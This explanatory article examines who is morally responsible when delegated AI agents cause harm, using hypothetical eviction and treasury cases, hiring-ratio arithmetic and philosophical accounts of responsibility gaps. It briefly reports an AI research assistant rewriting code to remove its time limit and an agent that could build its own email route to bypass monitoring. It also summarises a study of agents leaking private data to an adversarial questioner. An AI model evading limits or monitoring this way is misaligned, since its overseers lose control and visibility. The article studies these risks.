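# Moral responsibility for what agentic AI systems do through delegation

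## What AI agents do and what it means to be responsible

Moral responsibility for AI agents, a subject in ethics, law and AI governance, concerns who should answer for harm that an AI system causes while doing work that a person or organisation has delegated to it. An agentic system pursues a goal over many steps, using software tools and often other AI agents, without instruction at each step. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. Dozens of steps may separate the principal's instruction from the harm, and several agents, companies and employees may have been involved in them. Harm can therefore result from the whole process rather than from any single output, which makes it harder to identify who is responsible.

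### How an agentic system works

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a book-length technical introduction, defines an agent as a system that perceives its environment, reasons about what to do, acts and observes the consequences, repeating this loop until it reaches the goal or uses up its budget. In *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic gives the example of a traveller who asks its model, Claude, to submit the receipts from a business trip. Claude plans to read each photo, extract the amount and the vendor, assign a category and file the claim, then works through these steps in order. If the expense system rejects a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, Claude may pause to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from the employer's shared drive. If the traveller agrees, Claude changes the plan and carries on.

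Anthropic divides an agentic AI system into four parts. The model supplies the reasoning. The harness is the instructions and limits around the model, such as a rule to flag any expense over a hundred dollars. Tools are the services the model can operate, such as email or expense software. Without them, the model could read a receipt but not file it. The environment is where the agent runs, and it determines which files, websites and systems the agent can reach.

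Often no single party controls all four. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that almost all of them run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, often under a layer of software from a different company. HubSpot, whose Breeze product lets customers build business agents, cannot foresee every way customers will use those agents, and the customers cannot inspect the underlying model.

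Long tasks also require memory, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that saves its plan to a separate store at the start. Otherwise the plan could be lost when the working text passes 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and the system cuts it short.

The same research system passes work between agents. The lead agent is an orchestrator, which divides the task among sub-agents. In this system, the sub-agents search in parallel and send back what they find. Anthropic's engineers learned that each handover must state an objective, an output format, the tools and sources to use, and the boundaries of the task. In early versions, the orchestrator might tell sub-agents little more than to research the semiconductor shortage. One sub-agent then looked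 into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. A delegation chain is a sequence of handovers from the principal to whoever or whatever finally acts.

People can keep some control over what an agent does by approving its steps. In Anthropic's products, a user can set each kind of action to run freely, wait for approval or never run. For example, Claude could be allowed to read a calendar at any time but have to ask before sending an invitation. A user can also approve a whole plan in advance. The survey by Staufer and colleagues, which had a cut-off date at the end of 2025, found that practice varied across the industry. Some command-line programming agents asked for confirmation before they edited files or ran commands. Several browser agents asked only before risky steps such as logging in or paying, and two of the five browser agents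 surveyed gave the user no way to step in before the task was over. Six of the 30 products were business platforms whose agents could start when an email arrived or a database changed, and then run with no person involved.

In all these arrangements, a person sets the end goal and the system works out the sub-goals and the means. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) argue that this division makes agents both useful and dangerous. A driverless taxi would be little use if the passenger had to specify every manoeuvre, but the more the car decides alone, the less a human oversees. They treat agency as a matter of degree across seven capacities, including representing the environment, planning, learning and working without outside control. Even a robot vacuum cleaner has a little agency. Agency in this sense does not imply a mind or a conscience, and Staufer and colleagues use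 words such as "pursue" and "choose" only as shorthand for computation.

### From one answer to a whole course of action

People can judge a chatbot's answer by asking whether it is true, fair or dangerous. A chatbot usually causes harm through a person who acts on its answer, for example by running malicious code it wrote. An agent, as Staufer and colleagues point out, can do the harm directly, for instance by breaking into a website. Judging an agent therefore means judging its trajectory, which is the whole sequence of its actions over time and their combined effects. Trajectories are hard to check against a list of correct steps. Anthropic's engineers found that their research agents could take quite different valid routes from the same request, so they graded the outcome and the general soundness of the process.

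Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and Evans (2025), in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, argue that the shift to AI agents raises questions that ethics and policy have yet to settle. In one of their examples, a lawyer tells an AI assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback, and the assistant causes a privacy breach by sending it beyond the firm's in-house team. The mistake is in who received the brief, even though the wording of every message may be faultless. Asking the lawyer who should receive it would have prevented the breach, but an assistant that asks about everything is of little use, so somebody has to decide how much it should find out before it acts.

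They also cite an AI research assistant that tried to remove a strict time limit by rewriting the code. An assistant that stays with a user for months influences which information and opportunities that person sees, so they want agents to serve the user's long-term well-being and society's norms as well as the user's immediate instructions.

They propose replacing static benchmarks with tests that reproduce real use over time, using permission systems, logging what agents do, and developing technical standards for settings where many agents interact. Most of this is engineering and regulation. The "new ethics" mainly applies old moral ideas (care, respect for autonomy and redress for errors) to a new object of judgement. The one court-tested dispute they cite involved a chatbot rather than a full agent. In November 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly offered a customer a discounted bereavement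 fare, and in February 2024 a tribunal held the airline to the offer. The tribunal could identify the one wrong answer and the company that gave it.

### An invented case: the tenant who had paid

In a harder, hypothetical case, a landlord with 2,000 tenancies tells an AI agent to cut rent arrears. The agent acts as orchestrator and splits the work among three sub-agents, one to rank the tenants, one to handle the notices, and one to prepare the court filings. A clerk in the landlord's office must approve each filing before it goes to court. The clerk approves 200 in four hours, an average of 72 seconds each. One of these filings is against a tenant who has paid the rent. The landlord's records show a debt because the tenant's bank transfer was recorded against the wrong account, and the tenant now faces eviction.

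The landlord never asked for a tenant who had paid to be evicted, and the clerk who approved the eviction didn't know it would have that effect. Whether either is responsible depends on what "responsible" means.

### Four senses of responsibility

In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) analyse the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor may be an AI system, an individual or an institution. The occurrence may be a decision, action or omission by a machine or by people, or a consequence such as an injury. They adapt four senses of responsibility from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to describe the link between actor and occurrence.

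Being causally responsible for an outcome means only being a cause of it. Porter and colleagues use a threshold test, under which a cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. It need not be the only cause or the main one. The landlord's instruction, the misplaced bank transfer, the filing and the clerk's approval all pass this test. Software and storms can both be causally responsible for outcomes.

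Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties of a position. A sub-agent has tasks, while people and institutions can also have legal duties and moral ones, such as the duty not to harm others without justification. Porter and colleagues add that, to be fair, a role assignment should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the support available, and not clash with the actor's other duties. The clerk's role seems unlikely to meet these criteria. Few people could compare a tenant's payment history with a court filing in 72 seconds, and if the clerk also has a target for clearing the queue, the target conflicts with the duty to check.

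Legal responsibility, or liability, is a duty to compensate someone or bear a penalty. In the common-law tort of negligence, claimants must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused them harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Someone can be liable without being to blame. For example, an employer can be liable for a wrong that an employee commits.

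Moral responsibility has two layers in Porter and colleagues' account. An outcome is attributable to people when they brought it about through their own voluntary conduct, and others may then fairly ask them for their reasons. This is close to answerability, which means owing others an explanation and justification of one's conduct. People are accountable, or more plainly culpable, when they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care they owed, so that they deserve resentment or blame. The clerk may well owe the tenant an explanation, but the tenant may find little to blame the clerk for after hearing how the landlord organised the work.

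Porter and colleagues exclude AI systems from both legal and moral responsibility. No legal system treats them as persons, and in the paper's view they are not moral agents because they cannot choose not to act as they do. On this view, "the ranking agent made an error" identifies a cause but not anyone who is responsible. It is as important to specify what someone is responsible for as to specify who is responsible. The clerk may be responsible for approving a filing unread but not for the misplaced transfer, and the landlord may be responsible for the pace of the approvals but not for this particular eviction.

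Blame and liability concern something that has already happened, while role responsibility concerns what an actor must do or prevent from now on. Porter and colleagues show how the two connect with a fictitious fatal collision at sea. A crewless ship loses its link to the operator on shore, switches to autonomous operation and fails to recognise another vessel in time, partly because salt has covered its cameras. Rain and salt were foreseeable, so someone had a duty to maintain the cameras before the collision, and anyone assigning blame can start by asking who held that duty.

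The political theorist Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that organisations should name particular people to watch for structural defects and to correct them or recommend corrections. If a disaster happens anyway, everyone knows whose duty it was to prevent it. A landlord, for example, could name someone to count wrongful eviction filings each week. That would make the next wrongful eviction easier to prevent and to judge, though it would not settle the blame for the first.

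### Control and knowledge

Philosophers since Aristotle have tied moral responsibility to two conditions. The control condition requires that the person could have acted otherwise and was not, for example, under duress. The knowledge condition requires that the person was not acting in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Porter and colleagues require both conditions, as well as causation, before they attribute an outcome to anyone.

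The clerk had formal control, because the clerk could have refused any of the 200 filings. Meaningful human control requires much more than a right to refuse. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to a person who understands it. Evidence from software development suggests that a right to refuse may offer little protection. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to take an action, though they reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Anthropic also commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom was shown one plainly dangerous command among the routine requests in a coding session. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after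 fifty or more earlier requests. The company cited these results when it moved most such approvals to an automated check.

A clerk handling court papers in a landlord's office may take more care than a tester with nothing at stake. But 150 of the clerk's 200 filings came after the fiftieth, and by then that care may have faded.

The landlord did not know that this tenant had paid, so it is doubtful whether the landlord meets the knowledge condition. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. He does not require an executive to have foreseen a subordinate's particular act, only that the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. A landlord who takes 200 cases to court based on a payment database should probably expect a few payments to be recorded in the wrong place. Thompson also rejects the plea that somebody else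 would have done the same thing, because if it excused one member of an organisation, it would excuse all the others too, and nobody would be responsible.

### Responsibility gaps and the problem of many hands

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that some machines leave nobody who meets the conditions for responsibility. An ordinary machine's manual describes what it will do, and anyone who operates it accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible. Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that stores images of the terrain it has crossed, uses them to estimate which ground is easy, and drives into a hole. The operator did not tell it to go there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle relied on data it gathered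 after landing. In another example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and a costly meeting goes ahead without the executive. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this.

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems someone should be responsible, although nobody meets the conditions. Matthias thought autonomous agents make matters worse because they act out of their maker's sight, so the maker may learn of a fault only much later. His main examples are machines that change by learning on the job. The landlord's agents need not learn this way, but they are still hard to predict because the landlord set a goal and left the steps open, and because each step depends on what the last one turned up. The effect on control and knowledge is similar. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer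 might be responsible for selling it without proper warning of the dangers. This concession is important because it shifts the question from the machine's behaviour to an earlier human decision. Philosophers still dispute whether any true gap remains once such decisions are taken into account.

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of finding who is responsible when many people contributed to an outcome. It predates AI agents and can arise without machines. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, observed that so many officials contribute in different ways to a modern state's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He thought that the usual responses, which rely on hierarchical or collective responsibility, distort the idea of responsibility, and he preferred to examine what each person caused and what excuses each person had. In his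 later work, he admits that this approach has a limit, because after an oil spill or a financial crisis, the combined faults of all the individuals can still look small beside the damage.

A responsibility gap can arise even when very few people are involved. Matthias's Mars vehicle has only an operator and a programmer, so an investigator knows whom to question but, if Matthias is right, will find that neither had enough control. In a government department, several officials may have known enough and been free to act differently, and the investigator has to identify them and weigh their shares of responsibility. A log of every handover helps with this problem of many hands because it shows who did what and who knew what. In a true responsibility gap, an investigator with a perfect log could only confirm that nobody met the conditions for responsibility.

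The tenant's eviction could be an example of either. If a bookkeeper noticed the misplaced transfer and said nothing, and the landlord ignored earlier complaints about wrongful notices, then some of the people involved in the filing are culpable, and the task is to identify them. But the payment records may have been reliable for years, the landlord may have tested the agents carefully, and nothing on the clerk's screen could have revealed the mistake. In that case, everyone involved behaved reasonably even though a tenant who paid the rent faces eviction.

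## Why acceptable steps can add up to a wrong

Stewart's *Ethical Non-Closure Under Agentification* (2026) argues that a process made of acceptable steps can still be wrong, which could explain how an eviction can be wrong even though everyone involved behaved reasonably. According to Stewart, ethical frameworks for AI mostly test single outputs, so a system can pass the test at every action while its whole trajectory does wrong. The term "non-closure" comes from mathematics. Even numbers are closed under addition because adding two of them always gives another even number, but odd numbers are not, since 1 + 3 = 4. On this view, acceptable actions are like odd numbers in that combining them can produce something that is not acceptable.

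Let T = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) be the actions a system takes over time. C(a) is true when an action meets the requirements for single actions, such as a fairness measure or a content policy. V(T) is true when the trajectory is a violation, for example because it discriminates systematically. A system shows ethical non-closure if it has a trajectory for which

C(aᵢ) = true for every i, and V(T) = true.

In words, every action passes, but the trajectory as a whole is still a violation. Stewart adds that no formula can work out V(T) from the pass or fail verdicts alone, because a harmless trajectory and a harmful one may both consist entirely of passes, and a formula given the same verdicts must return the same answer for both.

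The paper is conceptual. Stewart calls C and V placeholders and offers no proof or experiment. The definition is also easy to satisfy, because if the test for individual steps approved everything, every harmful system would count as an example of non-closure. Non-closure matters only if it still occurs when each step must pass a reasonable test.

### Deferral, distribution and laundering

Stewart describes three ways in which acceptable steps could add up to a wrong. One is harm deferral, in which each action is permissible when it is taken and the harm arrives later. For example, a financial adviser might recommend twenty investments that are each reasonable but together leave all of the client's savings dependent on the property market.

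In harm distribution, the harm comes from a combination of actions, none of which causes it alone. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested a version of this with AI agents that each held one harmless table of data. One agent could match customer numbers to names, another could match them to medical purchases, and a third could link products to illnesses through insurance claims. A questioner who combined their answers could learn that a named customer with no diagnosed heart condition was checking himself for one. When the agents only reasoned before answering, two of the three models blocked just 31% to 39% of the sensitive questions. When the agents pooled their records of past questions and any one of them could veto an answer, they blocked 86% to 90%. The researchers had given the questioner a correct plan of attack, so the leaks are close to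 a worst case. The questioner was also an adversary, which makes it easier to say who did wrong than in an ordinary delegated task.

In harm laundering, the system follows a permissible plan, every sub-goal complies with the rules, and responsibility "washes out" as the system splits up the goal. The landlord's agent, for example, splits the instruction to cut arrears into three lawful tasks, none of which includes deciding whether this tenant should lose a home. A bioethicist writing in Undark (2026) calls it "responsibility laundering" when people excuse themselves by saying the agent did it.

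These categories overlap. The adviser's portfolio is a case of both distribution and deferral, and laundering concerns who answers for a harm more than how it came about.

### The hiring calculation

Stewart's clearest example is a three-stage hiring process. A rule requires a protected group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the majority's, and an auditor applies the rule to each stage separately.

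| Stage | Majority pass rate | Protected group's pass rate | Ratio at this stage | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV screening | 90% | 72% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Skills assessment | 80% | 64% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Interview scoring | 64% | 51.2% | 0.80 | 0.512 |

If 1,000 people from each group apply, about 461 from the majority and about 236 from the protected group pass all three stages. The ratios multiply because each stage selects only from those who passed the previous one, so the overall ratio is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. To keep the overall ratio at 0.8, each stage would need a ratio of about 0.93, the cube root of 0.8. With ten stages, each would need about 0.98.

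Computer scientists knew of this problem before AI agents were used in hiring. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) showed that a process made of fair stages can be unfair under one common definition of fairness. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) found that the unfairness can be arbitrarily large even with only two stages. Its example is a company that hires a team and later promotes the team's best performer. A person's chance of promotion then depends on which colleagues the company hired onto their team, and an audit of either stage alone would miss this.

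### When checking single steps is enough

Stewart names three conditions under which checking each action may suffice. Observability means that the auditor can see everything that affects whether an action complies. Memory can break this condition, because a recommendation may look innocent while depending on a hidden profile of the user. Decomposability means that the pass or fail verdicts alone determine whether the trajectory passes, regardless of what the actions were or what order they came in. The hiring process lacks this property. Its three stages all pass whether each has a ratio of 0.95 or 0.80, but the overall ratio passes in the first case, at 0.86, and fails in the second, at 0.512. Monotonicity means that adding a compliant action to a compliant trajectory never produces a violation. The hiring process fails this condition at the skills assessment, which passes its own test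 but lowers the running ratio from 0.80 to 0.64.

Stewart's example of a system that step-by-step checks can govern is a spam filter that classifies each email separately, with no memory of earlier ones.

Stewart presents the conditions as heuristics, and they differ in strength. Monotonicity alone is enough, because a trajectory that starts without a violation stays that way if no acceptable action can ever create one. But this nearly restates the conclusion. Observability is not enough, since the hiring auditor could see every pass rate and still approve all three stages. The conditions are more useful for choosing a remedy, such as inspection for hidden memory, or a running count or stricter limit on each step for a total that creeps upwards.

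Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied agents working in sequence, each of which may leak at most ε about its own private data. Assuming the agents' private data are independent, they proved that the final output of N agents leaks at most (2ᴺ − 1)ε, which is 7ε for three agents and 31ε for five. They conclude that a privacy limit on each agent cannot by itself guarantee the privacy of the system. But a designer who knows N can use their bound to set stricter limits that do work, by dividing the total allowance by 2ᴺ − 1.

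Stewart writes that the thesis would need revision if measures on single actions could provably bound the disparity of a whole trajectory. They can when the number of stages is known, as a limit of 0.93 does for three stages. The argument is stronger when nobody knows the number of steps in advance, because a limit of 0.93 fails at the fourth stage and any fixed limit below 1 fails eventually.

### Parfit's harmless torturers

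Parfit (1984) gives an older philosophical model of distributed harm in *Reasons and Persons*. He imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim. In the Bad Old Days, each torturer turns a switch on their victim's machine a thousand times. No victim can feel the difference made by a single turn, but after a thousand turns the victim is in severe pain. Then the routine changes, and each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit thinks that each of these Harmless Torturers acts just as wrongly as in the Bad Old Days, and he offers two ways to explain why.

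One way to explain the wrong is to add up everything a single torturer does, since a tiny increase in pain for each of a thousand victims makes a large total. This requires that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, which Parfit accepts. A long series of unnoticeable changes can plainly make pain worse or better, and it could not do so if none of the changes did.

The other approach is to consider what the torturers do together. An act that harms nobody by itself may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Parfit applies this principle only where each member of the group knows the facts and believes that enough of the others will act.

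To choose between these explanations, Parfit imagines a day when only one torturer comes to work. The victims are already in pain from natural causes, and the torturer presses the button once. Many people think this is not wrong. If they are right, the effects of one person's act cannot explain what is wrong on a day when all the torturers work, because each torturer's act has the same effects on that day. Parfit was inclined to think that the lone torturer does act wrongly, but in 1984 he preferred the explanation that appeals to what the group does together, because fewer people would dispute it.

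Four years later Parfit changed his mind. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) says that nobody ever needs to appeal to the effects of groups. Suppose the machines are already half primed when someone presses the button. It makes no difference to the victims whether other torturers or a flash of lightning primed the machines, and Parfit thinks it makes no difference to the moral objection either. The case has since led to other questions. In *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, McMahan (2021) discusses what people may do to defend themselves against many attackers who each inflict a small harm.

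An agent that takes a thousand steps for one principal looks more like a torturer in the Bad Old Days than like the Harmless Torturers, whom Stewart cites. In the Bad Old Days, one torturer turned one switch a thousand times, and we can condemn the result without a theory of group action. The landlord likewise did one thing, starting the agent, which led to 200 court filings. The Harmless Torturers fit better where separate firms or people each contribute a little, which raises questions of complicity in collective wrongs. The Harmless Torturers also know what the button does, whereas the landlord did not know that the tenant had paid.

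### Giving each check a wider view

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, can object that non-closure appears only when the test of each step is too narrow. On Parfit's account, an act's consequences include everything that would not have happened without it, even when other people's acts are also part of the cause. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent that has to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent reads customer records, saves them to a file and sends an email that contains the raw data. The paper presents these steps as individually safe, but a consequentialist would say that the email was wrong when the agent sent it.

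In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) propose a check that runs before each action. Roughly, software outside the agent takes as input which agent is acting, what it has done so far, what it proposes to do next and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability of a violation. The check still assesses one action at a time, but it takes the history into account. An email to an outsider might usually pass but fail just after the agent has opened a confidential file.

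Some gaps in responsibility remain even when we take a wider view. Parfit's draft discusses a case from the philosopher Donald Regan in which two people must each choose A or B without easy communication. The outcome is best if both choose B, second best if both choose A, and bad if they differ. If both choose A, each has done the best they could given the other's choice, but together they could have done better. Parfit's solution is to judge sets of acts as well as single ones, so that each person can act rightly while the pair acts wrongly. He holds that only individuals can deserve blame, so no one is to blame when only the pair has acted wrongly. A wronged tenant could therefore be right that the process was wrong and still have no one to resent.

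Deferred harm is also hard to detect by reviewing only past steps. Whether the adviser's third investment is dangerous depends on the next seventeen, which the agent may not have chosen yet.

### What agents add to an old problem

Organisations produced wrongs out of acceptable steps long before they used AI, and regulators responded by assessing the whole process. The 1978 US hiring guidelines contain the four-fifths rule behind the 80% figure, and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) still had them in force in 2024. They apply the rule first to the "bottom line", the total selection process, and normally call for an examination of each component only if the total shows an adverse impact. An official following them would catch Stewart's hiring process straight away. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EEOC planned to rescind its part of the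 guidelines, with a final rule projected for November.

Security engineers know the pattern too. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents may reach a forbidden result by combining their abilities, even if neither can reach it alone. For instance, if one employee can register suppliers and another can pay them, together they could pay a supplier that does not exist. Spera concedes that the mathematical observation is not new. Spera works for a company and has filed for a patent on the method.

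Stewart tries to separate what agents add from the effects of scale and composition. The designer of a composed system fixes how its parts connect, whereas the steps an agentic system takes depend on information and plans that did not exist at design time. The three-stage hiring process is merely composed by Stewart's classification, so the clearest example of acceptable steps adding up to a wrong is not an example of what agents add.

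Stewart's two real cases also involve systems that are not agentic. The first is a healthcare algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their costs. It scored patients but did not plan or delegate. Stewart reports that Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than other patients with the same risk score. The harm came from a human decision to use cost as a measure of need, and Stewart accepts that the case is not pure non-closure. The second case is video recommendation, where each suggestion may comply with content policy while the sequence leads a viewer towards extremism. Recommenders use a viewer's history, but they do not carry out a delegated task with tools, and researchers dispute whether they cause radicalisation or follow tastes viewers already have.

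Kaptein and colleagues give better reasons to think that agents are different, though they too report no experiments, and all three are affiliated with the same company. An agent may take a different route each time it runs the same task, choose its tools as it goes, and need anywhere from a few steps to thousands. An agent that can write code might build its own way to send email and so bypass the one its employer monitors. Delegation also combines agents in ways that nobody planned. In their example, a bank separates an advisory agent from a trading agent to protect confidential information. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal, passes a task to the trading agent, and gets back an answer that it now holds alongside the restricted data, although neither agent has broken a rule by itself.

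When a form passes the same three desks every time, an inspector can test the procedure once and set a limit for each desk. The inspector can't do this with an AI agent that plans its own steps, because there is no fixed procedure to test. The difference is one of degree, since bureaucracies also improvise.

### Judging plans and memory

Stewart concludes that ethics should assess plans, delegation structures, memory and trajectories as well as actions. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) describes a shift from testing an agent's replies to testing its trajectory, the complete record of its actions, so Stewart's charge of neglect applies more to regulation than to safety research. Many of these tests could still miss an unforeseen harm, because experts choose the risks beforehand and write fixed rules to detect them.

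Plans matter because two systems can take the same action for different ends. Sending an email may be harmless in itself but wrong as a step in a plan that nobody authorised. Stewart wants people to approve plans before agents carry them out, which is feasible when an agent writes its plan down but much harder when the priorities are implicit in the model. Stewart also thinks a system that intended harm and failed differs morally from one that never intended it. That is doubtful if AI systems are not moral agents, as Porter and colleagues hold. Even if they are not, a plan can be evidence about the people involved. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for tort law, would use the log of exchanges between a person and an AI system to find where the work departed from what the person had authorised.

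Memory raises a different difficulty because a system can build up a profile of someone without ever making a decision that an auditor could examine. Suppose the landlord's ranking agent stores each tenant's complaints and begins to treat frequent complainers as likely defaulters. Every entry may be accurate, but the tenant still moves up the list for having complained. Stewart proposes that people should be able to see what a system stores and infers about them, learn when that information affects a result, and have it corrected or deleted. The system should also be unable to reconstruct deleted information from what remains. Stewart rates showing people the memory as highly feasible and preventing reconstruction as the least feasible. None of these measures would cover information held implicitly in the model's weights.

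## What is lost when a task passes from agent to agent

Stewart's list of things to assess also includes delegation structures, meaning who passes work to whom. These are harder to inspect than a written plan because each agent in the chain has only part of the information about the task. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegating involves splitting up a task, transferring authority, and settling who will be accountable for the result. All three work at Google DeepMind, and their paper is a design proposal rather than an experiment.

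### One handover, step by step

Suppose the treasurer of a small firm has $50,000 in the bank for wages due in 30 days. The treasurer asks an AI agent to earn some interest on the money in the meantime without risk. The agent acts as orchestrator and tells a sub-agent to place up to $50,000 in the low-risk product with the best rate. The sub-agent puts the whole sum into a 90-day deposit that pays well but doesn't allow early withdrawal. The money is safe, but the firm can't withdraw it on payday.

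The treasurer knows that the money is for wages. The orchestrator has this information too if the treasurer mentioned it or if it can read the payroll calendar, but the instruction to the sub-agent leaves it out. A handover can state an objective, an output format, the tools and the boundaries, as Anthropic's engineers recommend, and still omit the reason the principal wants the task done. The treasurer used "low-risk" to mean that the money would be there on payday, but an agent that has only the instruction may take it to mean that the bank is unlikely to fail.

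An orchestrator that passes on everything it has may expose private information, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that this exposure may grow with the amount of background a task requires. Tasks that need little background are easier to give to less trusted agents. A careful designer may therefore prefer short instructions and accept some misunderstandings.

When an agent delegates a task, it passes on its authority more completely than its purpose. A sub-agent with access to the firm's bank account can make a 90-day deposit as easily as a 30-day one.

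The sub-agent sees the instruction and the bank's list of products. Whether it questions the instruction depends on what Tomašev and colleagues call the zone of indifference, a term from the study of human organisations for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. They argue that in current AI systems, safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone, and a model complies with any request that doesn't clearly break a rule. By that account, the sub-agent would not question a bank deposit, which breaks no rule. In a longer chain, a small misunderstanding can pass through every agent because each one forwards the task without examining it.

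An authority gradient, a term from aviation, is a gap in rank, skill or experience wide enough to hinder communication and cause errors. A senior person may overestimate what a junior one knows and give too vague an order, or the junior may see a problem and keep quiet. Similarly, a capable orchestrator may give a weaker sub-agent a task beyond its abilities, and the sub-agent may accept it because language models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with whoever is instructing them.

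Tomašev and colleagues want designers to build in some friction, so that an agent questions its delegator or asks a person when a request is technically safe but ambiguous in context. They recognise that constant questions would lead people to approve by habit, as users of Claude Code seem to do, so they would reserve the friction for critical or uncertain tasks. This should help when the agent that acts can detect the ambiguity, but the treasurer's sub-agent had no information about the wages, so the order looked clear to it. The orchestrator might have noticed the conflict, but it didn't learn about the deposit until the money had gone.

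### Authority, knowledge and the power to stop

Someone who does a job alone has the authority to do it, knows the reason for it and can stop. Delegation divides these among several parties. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, describes an orchestrator as having nominal authority over a task but little view of its sub-agents' reasoning, while a sub-agent controls what actually happens but lacks the wider context. In the treasurer's case, the division looks like this:

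| | Authority | Information | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasurer | Set the task and the $50,000 limit | The wage date, but not the chosen product | Can shut the agents down, given enough warning |
| Orchestrator | Directs the sub-agent | Perhaps the wage date, and whatever the sub-agent reports | Can cancel the task until the sub-agent places the order |
| Sub-agent | Only what came with the instruction | The terms of the deposit, but not the wage date | Can decline or ask before placing the order |

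The sub-agent was in the best position to prevent the mistake and had the least reason to do so.

Solozobov, an independent researcher whose analysis is so far untested, says that a chain of command settles who bears ultimate responsibility in a human organisation, and that multi-agent systems have no equivalent. This is too strong for an orchestrator and its sub-agents, which do form a hierarchy, but it can be harder to find out why a sub-agent made a choice than why an employee did. An orchestrator can prompt a sub-agent to explain why it chose the 90-day deposit, much as an office manager can ask an employee, but Tomašev and colleagues caution that the reasoning a model writes out does not always match what went on inside it.

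The power to stop an agent also depends on having time to use it. An article on AIhub observes that autonomous systems act faster than human overseers can intervene. The bioethicist writing in Undark proposes that an agent's owner should have "interrupt authority", an absolute right to pause or disable it without penalty from their institution. This would protect a treasurer who halts a costly automated process on a hunch, but it wouldn't help one who hears about the deposit a second after the bank has accepted it.

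Information also gets lost on the way back up. When A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A often cannot monitor C, because A may have no agreement with C or B may not want to reveal its supplier to its client. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B monitor C and send A a cryptographically signed summary. In their sample summary, a completed sub-task has a quality score of 0.87 and used five hours of processor time. A is then checking B's ability to check C, so the paper suggests that an independent body certify B. But a score covers only what B chose to measure, so the 90-day deposit would score well for its interest rate.

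They would also let an agent delegate only work whose outcome someone can verify precisely, and have it keep dividing a task until every piece meets that standard. This makes each handover safer, but as the hiring calculation showed, every piece can pass while the whole fails. Someone can easily verify that the deposit is low-risk and has the best available rate, even though the firm still can't pay its staff.

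Handovers matter most when nobody can undo the result. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending it, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database. If a reversible sub-task fails, the system may give it to another agent automatically. If an irreversible and critical one fails, the system must stop or refer it to a person. For long chains they add "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or halt and ask the human principal for fresh authority. Only halting to ask would have saved the wages. Accepting liability settles who pays, and an agent can pay only if a company backs it or has put up money in advance.

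They also say that irreversible tasks call for steeper authority gradients, which is hard to reconcile with their account of how steep gradients cause errors. Tighter control from above makes sense when an agent is about to move money, but making the sub-agent less likely to object at that moment would be a mistake.

### Who owns what an agent did

A conceptual framework in the journal *Digital Society* calls the problem a "responsibility cascade". SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) summarises it as moral responsibility draining away across the steps of an agentic workflow. This fairly describes what can happen to knowledge and control, which tend to weaken with each handover, but it seems less true of duties. The treasurer had a duty to see that the staff got paid before any agent was involved, and still has it however many sub-agents the orchestrator starts.

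*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related problem with robots, a "consent gap" in which no identifiable consent, direct or delegated, authorises the specific thing a robot does. The paper focuses on people whose bodies and surroundings the robot affects. The treasurer's case is a milder version, since the treasurer agreed to earn interest but not to lock the money away.

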